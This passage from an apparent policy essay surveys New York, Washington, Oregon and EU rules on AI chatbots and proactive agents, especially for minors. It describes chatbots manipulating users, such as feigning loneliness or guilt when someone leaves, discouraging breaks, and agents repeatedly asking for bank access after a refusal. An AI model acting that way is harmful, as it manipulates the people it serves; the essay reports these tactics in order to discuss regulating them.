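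The restriction on memory would affect proactive agents more than the rule on questions would, because an agent could hardly remind a 16-year-old about something personal they mentioned the day before. The act's limit on engagement is weaker than it sounds, because it forbids optimising for engagement only where that overrides the system's safety guardrails. Civil penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

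OpenAI can't avoid the act just by telling minors not to use dots. An operator that offers any of the prohibited features must check users' ages and can't simply take their word that they are adults. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State argued the bill would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools. "Ban" seems too strong for an act that doesn't restrict ordinary questions and answers, but the council has a point about reminders.

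A Washington law signed in March 2026 comes closest to regulating messages that prompt users to return. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a companion chatbot. These techniques include prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. The House's version of the bill, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), also lists discouraging breaks and feigning loneliness or guilt when someone tries to leave, which are close to the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. But the law would probably still allow a chatbot to send a teenager twenty restaurant suggestions a day, since none of them offers emotional support.

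Oregon has also restricted manipulative engagement, and both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns businesses that complying with California's law won't be enough, because that law lacks these restrictions. Eichen and Leong report that the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader, covering any public conversational AI service that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it is a companion.

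Adults who use a general assistant have to rely mostly on ordinary consumer-protection law. Eight states used it in October to sue OpenAI, accusing the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. Such laws can cover a deceptive message, but they would be hard to use against one that is true but unwanted.

In the European Union, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The European Commission may issue guidance on specific practices, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made. An agent that keeps asking for access to a bank account after a refusal would fit that description. But the act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public. That includes social networks such as Instagram but generally not private assistants, so Article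 25 probably protects people less from agents than from social networks.

The Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act could fill this gap, but it doesn't bind any company while it is only a plan. Its 2025 consultation covered manipulative and addictive design in consumer services more generally. Lawmakers who want to protect adults could also regulate unrequested contact itself, which would avoid arguments over which chatbots count as companions. They could require every agent to have one setting that stops all unrequested messages except those the user has marked as urgent, and forbid companies from asking users to turn it off.
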